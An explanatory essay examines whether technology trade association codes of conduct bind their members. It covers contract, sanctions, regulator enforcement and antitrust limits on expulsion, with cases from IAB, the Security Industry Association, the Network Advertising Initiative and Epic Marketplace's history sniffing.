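# Do technology trade association codes bind members who break them?

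## What an association code is and how it could bind a member

A trade association is a non-profit organisation that companies in one line of business set up and fund to advance their shared interests. It lobbies governments, runs conferences and sometimes writes rules for its industry. US tax law classes trade associations as business leagues. A league must work to improve conditions for a whole line of business, and none of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder, according to *Exemption requirements*, a summary of the rules by the US tax agency, the IRS. Dues are the typical source of income, according to the IRS's *Membership composition*, though an association can get most of its money elsewhere if its members' support remains meaningful. The IRS adds that an association that lobbies may have to tell members how much of their dues pays for the lobbying.

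A board of directors governs the association, and in many associations the officers come from member companies. This is awkward when a member misbehaves, because the people deciding whether to punish it may compete with it or sell to it, and its dues help fund the association.

Many associations adopt an association code, a set of conduct rules that members agree to follow. According to the OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 schemes in consumer markets, companies take part to look better to customers and governments, to hold competitors to a common standard and, often, to head off a law that could cost them more. Discipline also helps members look better. ASAE's *An Association's Guide to Disciplinary Actions* (2024), written for people who run associations, recommends punishing misconduct because it protects the association's brand. A code can also deter conduct that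 no law forbids, as Pitofsky (1998) argued in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* while chairing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency.

All of this depends on the code having some force. That is now also in doubt in artificial intelligence, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a self-regulator modelled on the body that oversees US brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

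### Codes, pledges, standards, certificates and laws

*The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework* (Terry, 2022) found that Australians use "code" for everything from aspirational statements that nobody enforces to rules with the full force of law, so the label does not settle the legal effect.

A pledge is a public list of commitments that companies sign without necessarily joining an association. Software makers that sign the *Secure by Design Pledge*, run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, promise to work in good faith for one year towards a list of security goals. The pledge is "voluntary and not legally binding". If a signatory makes no measurable progress, CISA encourages it to explain what it tried. CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it, according to its *Secure by Design Progress Reports*.

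A technical standard sets requirements for a product, process or system, and a company can meet them without joining an association. Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product or process meets the requirements. The organisation that writes a standard often does not certify companies against it. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that ISO, the international standards body, does not issue certificates, so a company that stops meeting a standard risks losing its certificate from the certifier, not from ISO. Associations sometimes combine membership with outside checks. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade association for online advertising, requires its general members to join a separate anti-fraud body and pass that body's verification process.

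A law covers every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, enforces industry codes that legislation prescribes, but not those that industries run themselves. Terry describes a hybrid code that no company has to sign, but that the regulator can enforce against any company that does. Only one such code, for groceries, existed when Terry wrote.

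An ordinary association code covers only those who join, so it can fail even if every member obeys it. From 1985, the US Direct Marketing Association let consumers join a list to avoid telemarketing calls, but it could sanction only its own members. According to the OECD, the government judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule with civil penalties. According to Terry, about 65 per cent of franchise systems signed up to Australia's voluntary franchising code of 1993, which collapsed within three years. Low coverage was one cause, and others included the code's weak content and a cut in government funding.

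### Four senses of "bind"

In the plainest sense, a code binds a member by contract. The member has promised to follow it, and somebody can enforce that promise. The Security Industry Association's *SIA Membership Code of Ethics* (2025), which covers makers and installers of security equipment, is "binding on all members". Each company must affirm, when it joins and at every renewal, that it has read and understood the principles, and membership commits it to comply.

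Who can enforce such a promise depends on who received it. Terry reports two arrangements from Australia's securities regulator. In one, the company contracts with a central body that has power to enforce the code. In the other, the company writes the code into its contracts with customers, who can then enforce it. A 2015 case involving National Australia Bank concerned the second arrangement. The bank first argued that its industry's code was merely "a desirable code of practice" with no legal effect, then conceded the point. The judge added that the relevant provisions would have had contractual force even without that concession. Kenneth Hayne, who led Australia's royal commission into financial misconduct, put great weight on the people a code protects being able to enforce it. Otherwise, he thought, the code risked being a "public relations puff".

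A code binds in a second sense when the association punishes breaches. An association may have the power to punish without using it, and codes differ in how much discretion they leave. The Security Industry Association's board "may vote to take action", so it is free to do nothing. IAB's procedures for non-compliance, which members agree to follow when they join or renew, leave less discretion. If a member does not fix a violation after a final decision against it, IAB tells the member that its membership is ending.

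Thirdly, a regulator or court may enforce the promise, though this usually requires a public claim. A company that tells customers it follows a code and then ignores it may have committed deception, which in US consumer law means a misleading public claim. Terry notes a similar route under Australian law. Because the regulator is policing the company's honesty about the code, a member that never mentioned the code in public may face little risk of enforcement. IAB's code partly closes that gap by saying that advertising companies that collect data on other firms' websites should state on their own sites that they adhere to its principles. A regulator can then check that statement against what the company does.

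A code binds a member in the last, behavioural sense if the member acts differently because of it. This can happen with hardly any formal duty. Pitofsky described the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's body for investigating complaints about advertisements. Compliance with its decisions was voluntary, but in the clear majority of the more than 3,500 cases it had handled since 1971, the advertiser dropped or changed the advertisement. This is decent evidence that challenged advertisers gave way, though they also knew that the division often passed refusals to the FTC. The cases provide no evidence about misleading advertisements that nobody challenged.

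An invented case shows how a code can bind a firm in one sense but not in another. Larkfield, which sells doorbell cameras, signs the membership form of an association whose code forbids members to sell customers' footage. It then sells footage to an insurer for a year. Larkfield has broken a contractual duty, so the code binds it in the first sense. But the association never finds out, so it doesn't punish Larkfield. Larkfield never told customers about the code, so a regulator has no false claim to pursue. The code hasn't changed the company's conduct either. A rival, Penhurst, belongs to no association and owes no duty under the code, but it follows the footage rule because its largest customer buys only from firms that do.

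### From rule to consequence

Every enforcement case requires a rule that covers the conduct, someone to detect the breach, someone to judge it, a sanction imposed by the association, and some consequence of that sanction outside the association. A sanction is a penalty for a breach, such as a warning, a fine, suspension or expulsion. The monitor is the person or body that checks members against the code, and may be the association's own staff or an outside organisation. The two codes already introduced handle these elements very differently.

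| Link | IAB | Security Industry Association |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Detailed duties on notice, consumer choice and data security | Ten broad principles |
| Detection | An outside monitor checks websites and takes complaints | The code names no monitor |
| Judgment | The monitor's final decision, which the association does not reopen | A board vote after a committee's recommendation, with no appeal |
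| Sanction | Termination for at least six months, if the member leaves the fault uncorrected | Letter of caution, suspension or expulsion |
| Consequence outside | Public reports, with uncorrected violations going to government agencies | The code provides for none |

An association's code can be worded so that its board has no breach to judge until another institution has ruled. The Security Industry Association's code requires members to refuse to knowingly sell products that support human rights abuses, but only where a government authority or self-regulatory body with jurisdiction over the member has "finally determined" that the product does so. The code's ban on knowingly breaking the law similarly applies only after a final order that nobody can appeal.

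The same body can detect breaches and judge them, or the work can be split among several. Under the IAB code, the Council of Better Business Bureaus, an outside organisation, does both. It takes complaints from the public, competitors and government agencies. This arrangement means that the member's competitors don't decide the case, and that the association acts only when the council has finished with a case and is still dissatisfied.

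The effect of losing membership depends mostly on who else cares about it. IAB must notify a member within 14 days of receiving an unresolved final decision, and the member can reapply after six months if it shows that it has remedied the practice. The code doesn't stop the company from selling advertising in the meantime. Australian solar retailers have more to lose. Terry reports that they generally need to be signatories to their industry's code to obtain government financial incentives for their customers, and that many regard signing as critical to staying in the market. The government there acts as a gatekeeper, a body that controls access to a market and can shut a rule-breaker out. The ACCC thought the consequences serious enough to seek an independent appeals process for retailers whose applications the scheme rejected.

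### The ladder of outcomes

Most enforcement ladders start with private correction, in which the monitor or association staff point out the fault and the member fixes it. This is not a sanction, because the member faces no penalty for having broken the rule, although the correction may be all that a customer wanted. IAB, for example, promises members "ample time and opportunity" to correct violations before it acts.

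The next step is a warning, such as the Security Industry Association's letter of caution. Stronger sanctions vary between schemes. The OECD found schemes that publicised non-compliance, withdrew the right to use a logo or imposed fines. *Compliance and monitoring*, Australian state government guidance from Consumer Affairs Victoria, adds corrective advertising and supplying a product free when a company breaks a rule. Suspension removes a member for a time, and expulsion ends its membership against its will. For a pledge, the equivalent of expulsion is delisting, when the organiser removes a company from the public list of signatories.

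Referral, in which an association or monitor passes the case to a government regulator, has no fixed place in the order of penalties. It can follow expulsion or replace it, and it can reach companies that were never members. It also doesn't guarantee that the regulator will act. Pitofsky explained that the FTC took referrals from the advertising reviewers seriously, but investigated for itself and acted only where it thought action appropriate.

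The formal ranking of sanctions is a poor guide to how much each one hurts a member. The OECD observed that expulsion may matter little if the scheme has low visibility or significance, while losing an operating licence or paying a large fine gives a company a strong reason to comply. A published finding that customers read could harm a company more than a suspension that nobody hears about.

### What the public record leaves out

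Suppose that members of an association break its code 40 times in a year. The association notices eight of the breaches, rules on four, punishes two and publishes one. An outsider would count one case, the same as for an association that had only one breach and published it. A low count can therefore mean that members rarely break the code, or that the association misses most breaches or doesn't publish them.

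The Security Industry Association's code does not require the board to publish sanctions, so the public might never learn of a letter of caution. An absence of published sanctions therefore does not prove that the board never imposed one. If an association hints that it enforces its code vigorously in private, outsiders have only its word for it.

Resignations also hide cases. A member facing a complaint can leave before the association rules, which is called resignation under investigation. The association then has no ruling to announce, and the company's name disappears from the membership list without explanation. The company may have left to avoid expulsion, or to save the cost of dues.

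Surveys of self-regulation have a different weakness. The OECD drew its 23 case studies from material supplied by governments, businesses, civil society groups and other experts. Most of the case studies had not been independently evaluated, and most dated from 2006–07. The selection also left out schemes that had largely failed, though the report describes two failures separately. The collection is useful for seeing how schemes arrange their rules and penalties, but it is much weaker evidence of whether members obey.

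Published decisions, court filings and companies' own announcements can show what happened in a particular case. To learn how often members break a code, somebody has to measure their conduct directly instead of relying on the association's count. Britain's business department did this in 2013, when it surveyed consumers about payday loans to see how far lenders followed industry standards from the previous year. According to the OECD, the lenders did not fully comply.

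## Membership contracts and the legal limits on expulsion

A company that joins an association makes a contract with it, and that contract normally incorporates the code by reference. The membership form commits the company to the association's bylaws (its internal constitution), and either the form or the bylaws commit it to the code. Under one clause of the agreement used by Prebid (2024), an advertising technology group, members promise to follow its policies, including the code of conduct and the bylaws, and to make their subsidiaries do the same. Membership of IAB UK, the British association for digital advertising, is subject to its constitution and lasts a year at a time.

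The yearly term matters when the rules change. Prebid can amend its policies on reasonable notice, and a member that objects can resign before the amendment takes effect, but it gets no refund. The Security Industry Association's ethics code took effect on 1 July 2020, but Ron Hawkins, the association's director of industry relations, told the trade news site SecurityInformed that existing members would have to adhere to it when they renewed. A company that renewed in June 2020 could go almost a year before the code bound it.

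An association that requires members to affirm its code at renewal can also lose a member without expelling it. A company that refuses can't renew, so the board doesn't have to prove a breach. *Be cautious of legal risks when drafting codes of conduct* (Williams, 2020) quotes the Security Industry Association's chief executive, Don Erickson, as saying that losing companies over the code would be acceptable. But signing a code is weak evidence of good conduct. IAB goes further and requires its members to have policies and procedures in place to comply.

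### Who decides, and by what vote

IAB's board adopted its code in February 2011, according to IAB's *Digital Media's Leading Trade Group Takes Self-Regulation to a New Level* (2011). The code incorporated principles that several advertising associations had already released together. Although these principles mostly describe what companies "should" do, IAB made compliance a condition of joining IAB, remaining a member or renewing membership.

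The Council of Better Business Bureaus, the outside monitor, judges individual cases under the IAB code. It gives a member it finds in violation a plan to correct the problem, and its final decision determines whether the membership ends. The code doesn't provide for a vote by IAB's directors or an appeal to them, so a member that thinks the council has the facts wrong has to persuade the council.

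The Security Industry Association's directors decide whether to discipline a member. Its *SIA Bylaws* (2017), which predate the ethics code, allowed two-thirds of the directors present to suspend a member for unpaid dues, for ineligibility or "for cause". The version approved in June 2023 (Security Industry Association, 2023) keeps the two-thirds vote but also lets the board censure or expel a member, and it lists failure to comply with the ethics code as a cause. The member must get at least 15 days' notice, with reasons, and a chance to be heard, in person or in writing, at least five days before the penalty takes effect. Whoever hears the member must have the authority to cancel the penalty. The ethics code allows no appeal against the board's decision.

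Expelling a member takes the votes of two-thirds of the directors present. The board has between 12 and 17 voting directors, and a majority of them makes a quorum, so if nine of 17 attend, six votes are enough to expel. Each director must be an employee or principal of a voting member company. Hawkins told SecurityInformed that the directors have their own code of ethics, which covers abstaining from decisions that might involve a competitor. Because the bylaws count the directors present, an abstention by a director who stays in the room has the same effect as a vote against expulsion.

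The bylaws also let the board expel a member for any "other good and sufficient cause". The board could rely on that phrase, rather than the ethics code's narrowly worded human rights principle, if it didn't want to wait for an authority to rule against a product. The member would then have had much less warning of what could get it expelled, which would probably help it if it sued.

### What an association or a customer could win in court

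An association rarely needs a court to punish a member, because it controls its own membership. It would gain little by suing for breach of the code, since contract damages normally cover only the claimant's own loss, and when a member misuses customers' data, the customers bear most of the loss. Neither IAB's code nor the Security Industry Association's sets a fine or other payment for a breach. It would be more straightforward for an association to sue for unpaid dues or to stop a former member from using its logo.

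A membership contract does not give an association a court's powers of investigation. The *Code of Conduct Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2023) of ASIS International, a membership organisation in the security field, states that ASIS cannot subpoena anyone or compel anyone to cooperate or attend a hearing. It encourages members to try to settle the matter between themselves first. An association can make cooperation a condition of membership, but the most it can do to a member that withholds documents is expel it.

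Customers are usually in a weaker position because they aren't parties to the membership contract. In the US and England, an outsider can generally enforce a contract only if it was meant to give that outsider enforceable rights. The Security Industry Association's code contains no promise that customers may sue to enforce it. National Australia Bank's customers were in a stronger position because their contracts with the bank included the banking code.

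An association can also offer customers help without giving them a right to sue on its code. The Associated Air Balance Council lets its members, who test and adjust heating and ventilation systems, issue a performance guaranty. A dissatisfied client can then complain to the council, which investigates and supervises the remaining work. One such complaint led to an expulsion and a lawsuit, which Norgle (1998) described in unusual detail in *International Test and Balance v. Associated Air and Balance Council*.

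### How courts review an expulsion

International Test and Balance, an Illinois firm, had a contract to balance the air system at a school in Utah. An engineering consultancy on the project complained in March 1997 that the firm wasn't finishing the job, and in April about the quality of a report. The council gave the firm 14 days to answer the first complaint, held a meeting on site and later sent two of its vice-presidents to check the firm's figures. In November the council's board put the firm on probation. The firm appealed. The board rejected the appeal in a written opinion and ordered the firm to complete the work and pay $4,728 for the investigation. The firm met few, if any, of the board's conditions. The board invited it to argue against expulsion, heard its president in April 1998, and expelled it almost 13 months after the first complaint.

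The firm asked a federal court to reinstate it until trial, and Judge Norgle refused. The firm had pleaded "wrongful expulsion" but offered no argument for that claim, so he decided the request under competition law. The council's board appeared to him to have followed its bylaws, and he treated this as a sign that the expulsion was reasonable.

English courts review whether an association has applied its own rules correctly. The leading case is *Lee v. Showmen's Guild of Great Britain* (1952). A committee of the guild, a body for travelling fairground operators, fined Lee £100 for "unfair competition" in a dispute over a fairground pitch, and the guild expelled him when he didn't pay. The Court of Appeal held that the meaning of the guild's rules was a question of law for the courts. It found that Lee had not broken them, so the fine and the expulsion were void. A clause making an association's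 decision final would not stop an English court from correcting such an error.

An association can also lose in court because it acted unfairly, even if the member did break a rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) listed authorities, including the English decision *Russell v. Duke of Norfolk* (1949), that required associations to give notice, a hearing and a chance to answer the charges before denying somebody a valuable right. In some of the American state cases that *Silver* cited, an association that skipped these steps could owe damages without the court examining whether it had good grounds, because nobody can reliably reconstruct what a fair hearing would have decided. Many of those cases involved labour unions and fraternal societies, however, and losing a union card can deprive a worker of a livelihood, whereas a company that loses its place in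 a trade association usually stays in business.

California's common-law right to fair procedure covers private organisations only if they are "quasi-public", as Miller (2022) explained for a federal appeals court in *Flaa v. Hollywood Foreign Press Association*. Unions and medical licensing bodies qualify, but the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, which then ran the Golden Globe Awards, did not. Miller added that it would not qualify even if a journalist needed membership to succeed. Many technology associations might fall outside the doctrine too. Members of the Security Industry Association have less need of it, because the bylaws already provide for notice and a hearing, and the ethics code commits the board to the processes in California's corporations statute.

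### Why rivals who exclude a company risk a boycott claim

Competition law can also limit expulsion, because members make the decision jointly and may be the expelled firm's rivals. A company acting alone can usually refuse to deal with another. When competitors agree to refuse together, they may be running a group boycott, which can violate the Sherman Act, the main US statute against agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without studying their effect on the market. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", by examining whether the agreement harms competition.

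The worst precedent for associations is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The guild's 176 dressmakers refused to supply shops that stocked cheaper copies of their designs, which neither patent nor copyright protected, because they wanted to stop other manufacturers from selling them. The guild sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and audited its members' books. It listed uncooperative retailers on red cards and fined members who sold to them. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because of threats.

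The boycott cut copying of dresses in the $16.75 range by 75 per cent, according to Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week*. Guild members sold more than 60 per cent of women's garments wholesaling at $10.75 or more, so most shops couldn't do without them. The Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order to stop the scheme. It called the guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and tribunals, and held that the commission had been right to refuse evidence that the scheme was reasonable and benefited everyone from workers to consumers. The Court added that the guild could not have organised a boycott to suppress copying even if copying had been illegal in every state.

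*Silver* concerned companies that had never joined the association that harmed them. Harold Silver's two Texas securities firms relied on private telephone wires to members of the New York Stock Exchange for instant price quotations. In February 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the wires, without warning Silver, and repeatedly refused to tell him why. One of his firms soon stopped operating, according to Silver. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the disconnection would be a per se antitrust violation in an ordinary industry. The exchange's members could not excuse it on the grounds that they had promised to obey the exchange's orders when they joined.

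The exchange had a defence that an ordinary association lacks, because a federal statute required it to police its members. The Court accepted that this duty could justify some restraints on competition, but not one imposed without giving Silver reasons or a chance to reply. The ruling did not make a hearing a general requirement of antitrust law; the lack of one mattered because it meant the securities statute could not justify the restraint. The Court also left open how it would treat a body whose individual disciplinary decisions a government agency could review. An agency could already review those of the National Association of Securities Dealers, the forerunner of FINRA, today's self-regulator for US brokers.

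In the third case, from 1985, a member was actually expelled. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers, and its members got a share of the profits that made their supplies much cheaper. Pacific Stationery, a member since 1958, broke the rules in 1977 by changing hands without notifying the cooperative, which expelled it the next year, according to Quimbee's *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co*, a summary for law students. The Supreme Court refused to presume that such an expulsion harms competition unless the cooperative has "market power or exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition" (quoted in Miller).

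### Does antitrust law stop associations from enforcing their codes?

The guild's enforcement system in the 1941 case was unlawful because companies that retailers couldn't avoid used it to destroy a competing kind of product. Some associations might cite these cases as a reason not to expel anyone. The 1941 decision, read alone, seems to support them, since the guild had almost everything that a serious enforcement system needs, including inspectors, tribunals and fines. But IAB's code has no comparable ban on trade, and it leaves other members free to buy from and sell to a company whose membership IAB has ended.

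*International Test and Balance* is a more direct test, and the association won easily at the preliminary stage. The firm had to show only a "better than negligible" chance of success, and failed. Only 85 of roughly 500 such firms in the country belonged to the association, and just one of about 12 in the Chicago area, so a firm could plainly compete without belonging. Judge Norgle quoted an earlier decision that called expulsion "the normal method by which a private association enforces its rules", and he thought blocking it would encourage members to ignore the association's standards. The ruling is persuasive on small associations, but it was only preliminary, and the firm never defined the market it was supposedly shut out of.

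The antitrust objection is much stronger when membership controls access to something that companies need. Norgle contrasted the council with the American Gas Association, a defendant in the 1961 Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners*. That association denied its seal of approval to a manufacturer's gas burners, and gas utilities then refused to supply gas for them, which made them unsaleable. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer's claim to proceed. An association therefore faces the least legal risk when expulsion does a member little harm. If it persuades a gatekeeper to turn away expelled members, companies have more reason to follow its code, but the expulsion looks more like a boycott.

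Who decided to turn the company away also matters. Film studios gave Hollywood Foreign Press Association members interviews that other journalists couldn't get, and two excluded journalists argued that the association had cut them off. Miller disagreed, because the studios controlled access to the stars and had themselves chosen to favour members. By the same reasoning, an association is safer if its customers independently insist on membership than if it organises them to do so.

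Several safeguards lower the risk further. *A Reminder to Trade Associations to Tread Carefully*, advice from the US law firm Winston & Strawn, recommends objective membership criteria, such as adherence to a specified code of conduct, and warns against rules that forbid members to deal with non-members. Giving a member notice, reasons and a hearing helps to show that the association is enforcing a standard rather than removing a rival.

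Keeping a member's competitors out of its disciplinary case also helps. In *International Test and Balance*, one of the people supervising the disputed work was a council officer employed by another member firm, and he gave that firm's business card to two contractors on the project. Judge Norgle said that this "raises questions", but the expelled firm still lost. IAB avoids this problem by using an outside monitor. It evidently considers automatic termination compatible with competition law, since its *Basic Antitrust Principles* forbids using the association for anticompetitive conduct.

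An association with a good defence may still have to pay to defend itself in court. After the refusal to reinstate International Test and Balance, the firm could still try to prove its claims at trial. A small association considering whether to expel a large member must consider legal fees as well as lost dues, and it can avoid both by sending a letter of caution instead.

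## Review by association staff in online advertising

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) is a US trade association for companies that place adverts on other firms' websites and apps, often using data about what a person has looked at elsewhere. NAI staff check whether members follow its code, whereas IAB uses an outside monitor. The NAI has published annual reports on what its staff found, so outsiders can follow some breaches from discovery to outcome.

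### Early collapse and the TRUSTe complaints

Advertising companies launched the NAI in 1999, and it adopted its first principles in 2000. The FTC unanimously applauded the principles, according to the NAI's *2014 Annual Compliance Report*, but still recommended a privacy law, which Congress never passed. Members let consumers opt out of adverts based on their browsing. When someone opted out, a member would place a cookie (a small file) in their browser as a signal to stop targeting it. Anyone who later deleted their cookies also deleted the opt-out.

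The NAI had only two members in 2002 and 2003, according to *The National Advertising Initiative* (2007). The World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, published the report under a subtitle that accused the NAI of failing at consumer protection and self-regulation. Associate members didn't have to follow the NAI's principles, so a company could join as an associate without taking on any obligation to consumers.

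TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, handled complaints about the NAI in these years. The World Privacy Forum listed the complaints from 2000 to 2007, including 30 about opt-out cookies in March 2002. Thirty complaints in one month suggest that the opt-out was unreliable or hard to use, though a complaint doesn't prove a breach and some complainants may have deleted their own cookies.

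The NAI adopted a new code in December 2008 that required the association to publish a compliance report every year. Membership recovered to 75 by mid-2011 and reached 103 by the time of the *2018 Annual Report*. That report gives the fullest account of how the NAI enforced its code.

### From application to referral

The NAI starts checking a company before it joins. In 2018, at least two staff members examined each applicant's business and privacy notices, a technologist evaluated its opt-out, and staff interviewed senior employees. A board subcommittee then considered the application, and the full board decided. The NAI admitted eleven companies that year. According to the NAI, some applicants over the years dropped or drastically changed whole lines of business that didn't fit the code. It gave no names or numbers, but the claim is plausible because applicants want membership and the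 NAI can withhold it.

Between annual reviews, the NAI uses software to check its members for problems. In 2018 its scanner monitored more than 340 web pages for changes to members' privacy notices, and staff tested the opt-out page by hand. Staff also received about 2,000 queries through the website, though only about a tenth of consumer queries concerned the NAI, its code or its members.

The annual review consists of a questionnaire, an interview with at least two staff members and a signed statement that the company complies and that its answers are true. Staff can test an opt-out or read the expiry date on a cookie, but for much of the rest they rely on what members tell them. For example, the code forbade members to let anyone use advertising data to decide who gets a job, credit or insurance, and staff checked this through the questionnaire and interview. They didn't audit data security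 in 2014 or 2015, although every member attested that its security was reasonable.

If staff think a member may have committed a material violation, they can send the case to the board's compliance committee and recommend a sanction. A material violation is a breach the association judges serious enough to sanction. In a Q&A about its 2016 report, the NAI defined it as a wilful or very serious breach, such as denying consumers a choice for an extended period, deliberately misleading them or refusing to cooperate with staff.

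If the committee finds a material violation, the full board may suspend the company or revoke its membership. The NAI may also publicly name the company and, if it refuses to comply, refer it to the FTC. Every step is discretionary, including the member's chance to address the board, which it "may be given" according to the NAI's guide to the process.

The board's directors are lawyers and compliance executives from leading member companies. In 2018 they included employees of Google, Yahoo and AppNexus, so a member's competitors could help decide its case. But the board sees only the cases that staff refer to it, so the outcome usually depends on what staff consider material. Members must also state publicly that they follow the code, and the FTC has pursued Google over such a statement.

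### How a broken opt-out became a correction

The 2018 report describes three investigations of possible material violations. In one, a member relied on another member's technology to target adverts and process opt-outs. The technology sometimes failed when people tried to opt out of the first member alone. Nearly everyone instead used the button to opt out of all members at once, which generally worked because it also opted them out of the technology's supplier.

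The member built a second opt-out as a backup but left it on the test version of the NAI's website, where consumers couldn't use it. The member was also running two advertising campaigns without the supplier's technology, so the supplier's opt-out didn't cover them. NAI staff found that the backup was missing during testing, and the member quickly fixed the problem.

Staff decided that the violation wasn't material because it was accidental, affected few users and was soon over. They imposed no sanction and didn't name the company. This seems reasonable for a mistake of this size, though the NAI didn't publish how many users were affected or how long the fault lasted. The NAI also attributed all three investigations to "incomplete information or misunderstandings", which doesn't seem to fit an opt-out that consumers couldn't reach.

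The weight staff give to fixing a breach quickly has a larger effect. Intent and the number of people affected bear on how serious the breach was, but how quickly the company fixed it mostly shows how the company behaved after staff caught the breach. A member that breaks the code by accident can usually avoid a sanction by doing what staff ask.

The other two investigations ended the same way. One concerned an opt-out that failed only when a tester had the NAI's site and the company's own site open in separate tabs. The second followed a member's public settlement over alleged violations of the US children's privacy law. Staff concluded that the code didn't cover that conduct, because its rule on children applied only to audience groups aimed specifically at them.

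### Ten years of findings

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) reported that its members complied with "the great majority" of requirements in 2009, and noted several areas for improvement (*Network Advertising Initiative Releases 2009 Annual Compliance Report*, 2009). Later reports were more favourable.

| Year | Members reviewed | Investigations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | – | Most requirements met, some improvements needed |
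| 2010 | – | – | – |
| 2011 | More than 60 | At least one (Epic Marketplace) | Breach found; three years of outside audits ordered |
| 2012 | – | – | – |
| 2013 | – | – | Opt-out glitches, fixed within 24 hours |
| 2014 | 92 | "A number of" | No material violation, no sanction |
| 2015 | 84 | "Several" | No material violation, no sanction |
| 2016 | – | – | No material violation, no sanction listed |
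| 2017 | – | 6 | No material violation |
| 2018 | 92 | 3 | No material violation, no sanction |
| 2019 to mid-2023 | – | – | – |

The 2013 entry comes from MediaPost's *NAI*, a commentary on a trade news site, and the 2017 entry comes from the NAI's announcement of that year's report. Because the count has gaps, it can't show that the NAI never suspended or expelled anyone. It does show that the NAI found no material violation from 2014 to 2018, so its procedure never reached the stage where the board could impose a sanction.

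In 2014 staff found about 20 breaches of the code, either broken opt-outs or missing disclosures, and members fixed them. Staff also posed as consumers and emailed members to ask how to opt out. Twelve emails bounced. Almost 85 per cent of the members that offered an email address replied promptly and usefully. In a similar test in 2018, only 70 per cent replied in the first round, but all had replied after three. The 2018 report called this "continued improvement", but the figures from the two years don't clearly support that, and the tests may have differed.

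A member can also avoid sanctions because the NAI hasn't yet begun to enforce a rule. The NAI's *2015 Annual Compliance Report* describes a public allegation that a member had tracked people by means other than cookies without giving them adequate notice or control. After what the NAI called an extensive investigation, the board decided that the alleged tracking had happened only on mobile devices. The board took no action because the NAI was then enforcing its code only on desktop and laptop browsers. The NAI began full enforcement in mobile browsers in September 2015.

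Staff sometimes checked a member's explanation themselves. An industry partner complained in 2015 that a member had targeted adverts for a sensitive mental health condition without consent. The member replied that it had chosen the adverts to suit the website and hadn't used anybody's browsing history. Staff visited the site with several browsers, including some with no history, and saw the same adverts each time. In another case that year, a member had listed health categories that would have required consent. It attested that it hadn't used them for targeting, and staff found no breach.

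MediaPost's *NAI Report Finds 100% Compliance, 'Glitches' And Dysfunction Too* said the NAI "essentially gave itself an A+ grade" for 2015. In its defence, the NAI says members speak more openly to staff when they don't have to fear publicity over every small mistake. In 2018 it described sanctions as "primarily" a deterrent and a way of getting members to respond. NAI's *Robust Self-Regulation* goes further and claims that the availability of sanctions "ensures" cooperation.

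This argument is partly convincing, since staff can't see inside members' systems and need their help. But there would be no sanctions on record whether the threat of them deterred every violation or was empty. Looking at a member that had something serious to hide can help distinguish the two.

Departures don't account for the clean record. The NAI's 2017 compliance report listed five companies, including LinkedIn, that ended their memberships and didn't complete that year's review. The NAI said they no longer ran the relevant advertising operations independently in the US. Nothing in that explanation suggests that they resigned while under investigation.

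### Epic Marketplace

Epic Marketplace was an advertising network and an NAI member. In July 2011 Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford University, reported that the company was secretly finding out which websites people had visited, including sites unrelated to Epic.

The technique, called history sniffing, worked because browsers show links to visited pages in a different style. Epic's code went through a long list of links in the visitor's browser and checked how the browser styled each one. The Register (2011) reported that the code could check thousands of links per second and that Mayer had found it on the sites of Flixster, a film site, and Charter, an internet provider. Mayer estimated that about half of people were using browsers that allowed this, according to MediaPost's *Epic Using 'History-Sniffing' Techniques*.

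Epic used the results to sort people into groups for advertising. The groups included "Incontinence" and "Pregnancy-Fertility Getting Pregnant", according to the FTC. Epic defended the practice as a way to measure the accuracy of data it bought from other companies, and said it didn't collect personally identifiable information. MediaPost's *Epic Abandons Controversial 'History-Sniffing' Practice* reported that Epic stopped the next month and that a test by Mayer found no further sniffing.

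The NAI opened a review after Mayer's post and published its findings later in 2011. It confirmed that Epic had run the sniffing code for at least two years, through an advertising system it got when it acquired another company. Epic had not adequately told consumers about the sniffing and had not told NAI staff during their annual reviews. The NAI called the conduct "inconsistent with the NAI Code". Mayer had found that the sniffing continued after a person opted out. The NAI found that Epic didn't store or use the data in those cases, but the sniffing code could still have been running.

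Epic deleted the data and admitted that it had fallen short of the industry's standards. The NAI thought this wasn't enough and required an independent audit every year for three years. It warned that it might suspend or revoke Epic's membership if an audit found further breaches. The audits count as a sanction, since they went beyond correcting the fault, and the NAI also named Epic publicly. But it let Epic remain a member in good standing while the audits ran, even though Epic hadn't told staff about the conduct during their reviews. The conduct would arguably have been a material violation under the definition the NAI gave for 2016.

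In August 2012 the NAI announced in *An Update on Compliance* (2012) that it was dropping the audit requirement because Epic's parent company had closed for economic and financial reasons. It promised to reinstate the audits if the business resumed, even under another name.

The FTC announced a settlement in December 2012, more than three months after the NAI had reported the closure. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2012), Epic sniffed browsing histories from March 2010 to August 2011 and could detect visits to more than 54,000 domains, including pages about bankruptcy and impotence. The FTC alleged that Epic had deceived consumers by falsely telling them that it collected information only about visits within its own network of sites, and by failing to disclose the sniffing.

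Neither charge depended on the NAI's code, so the FTC could have brought the same case against a company that had never joined. The 20-year order banned history sniffing and required Epic to destroy the data within five days of receipt of the order, but it included no fine. It also covered Epic's parent companies and successors, so it applied more broadly than the NAI's audit agreement with a business that had closed.

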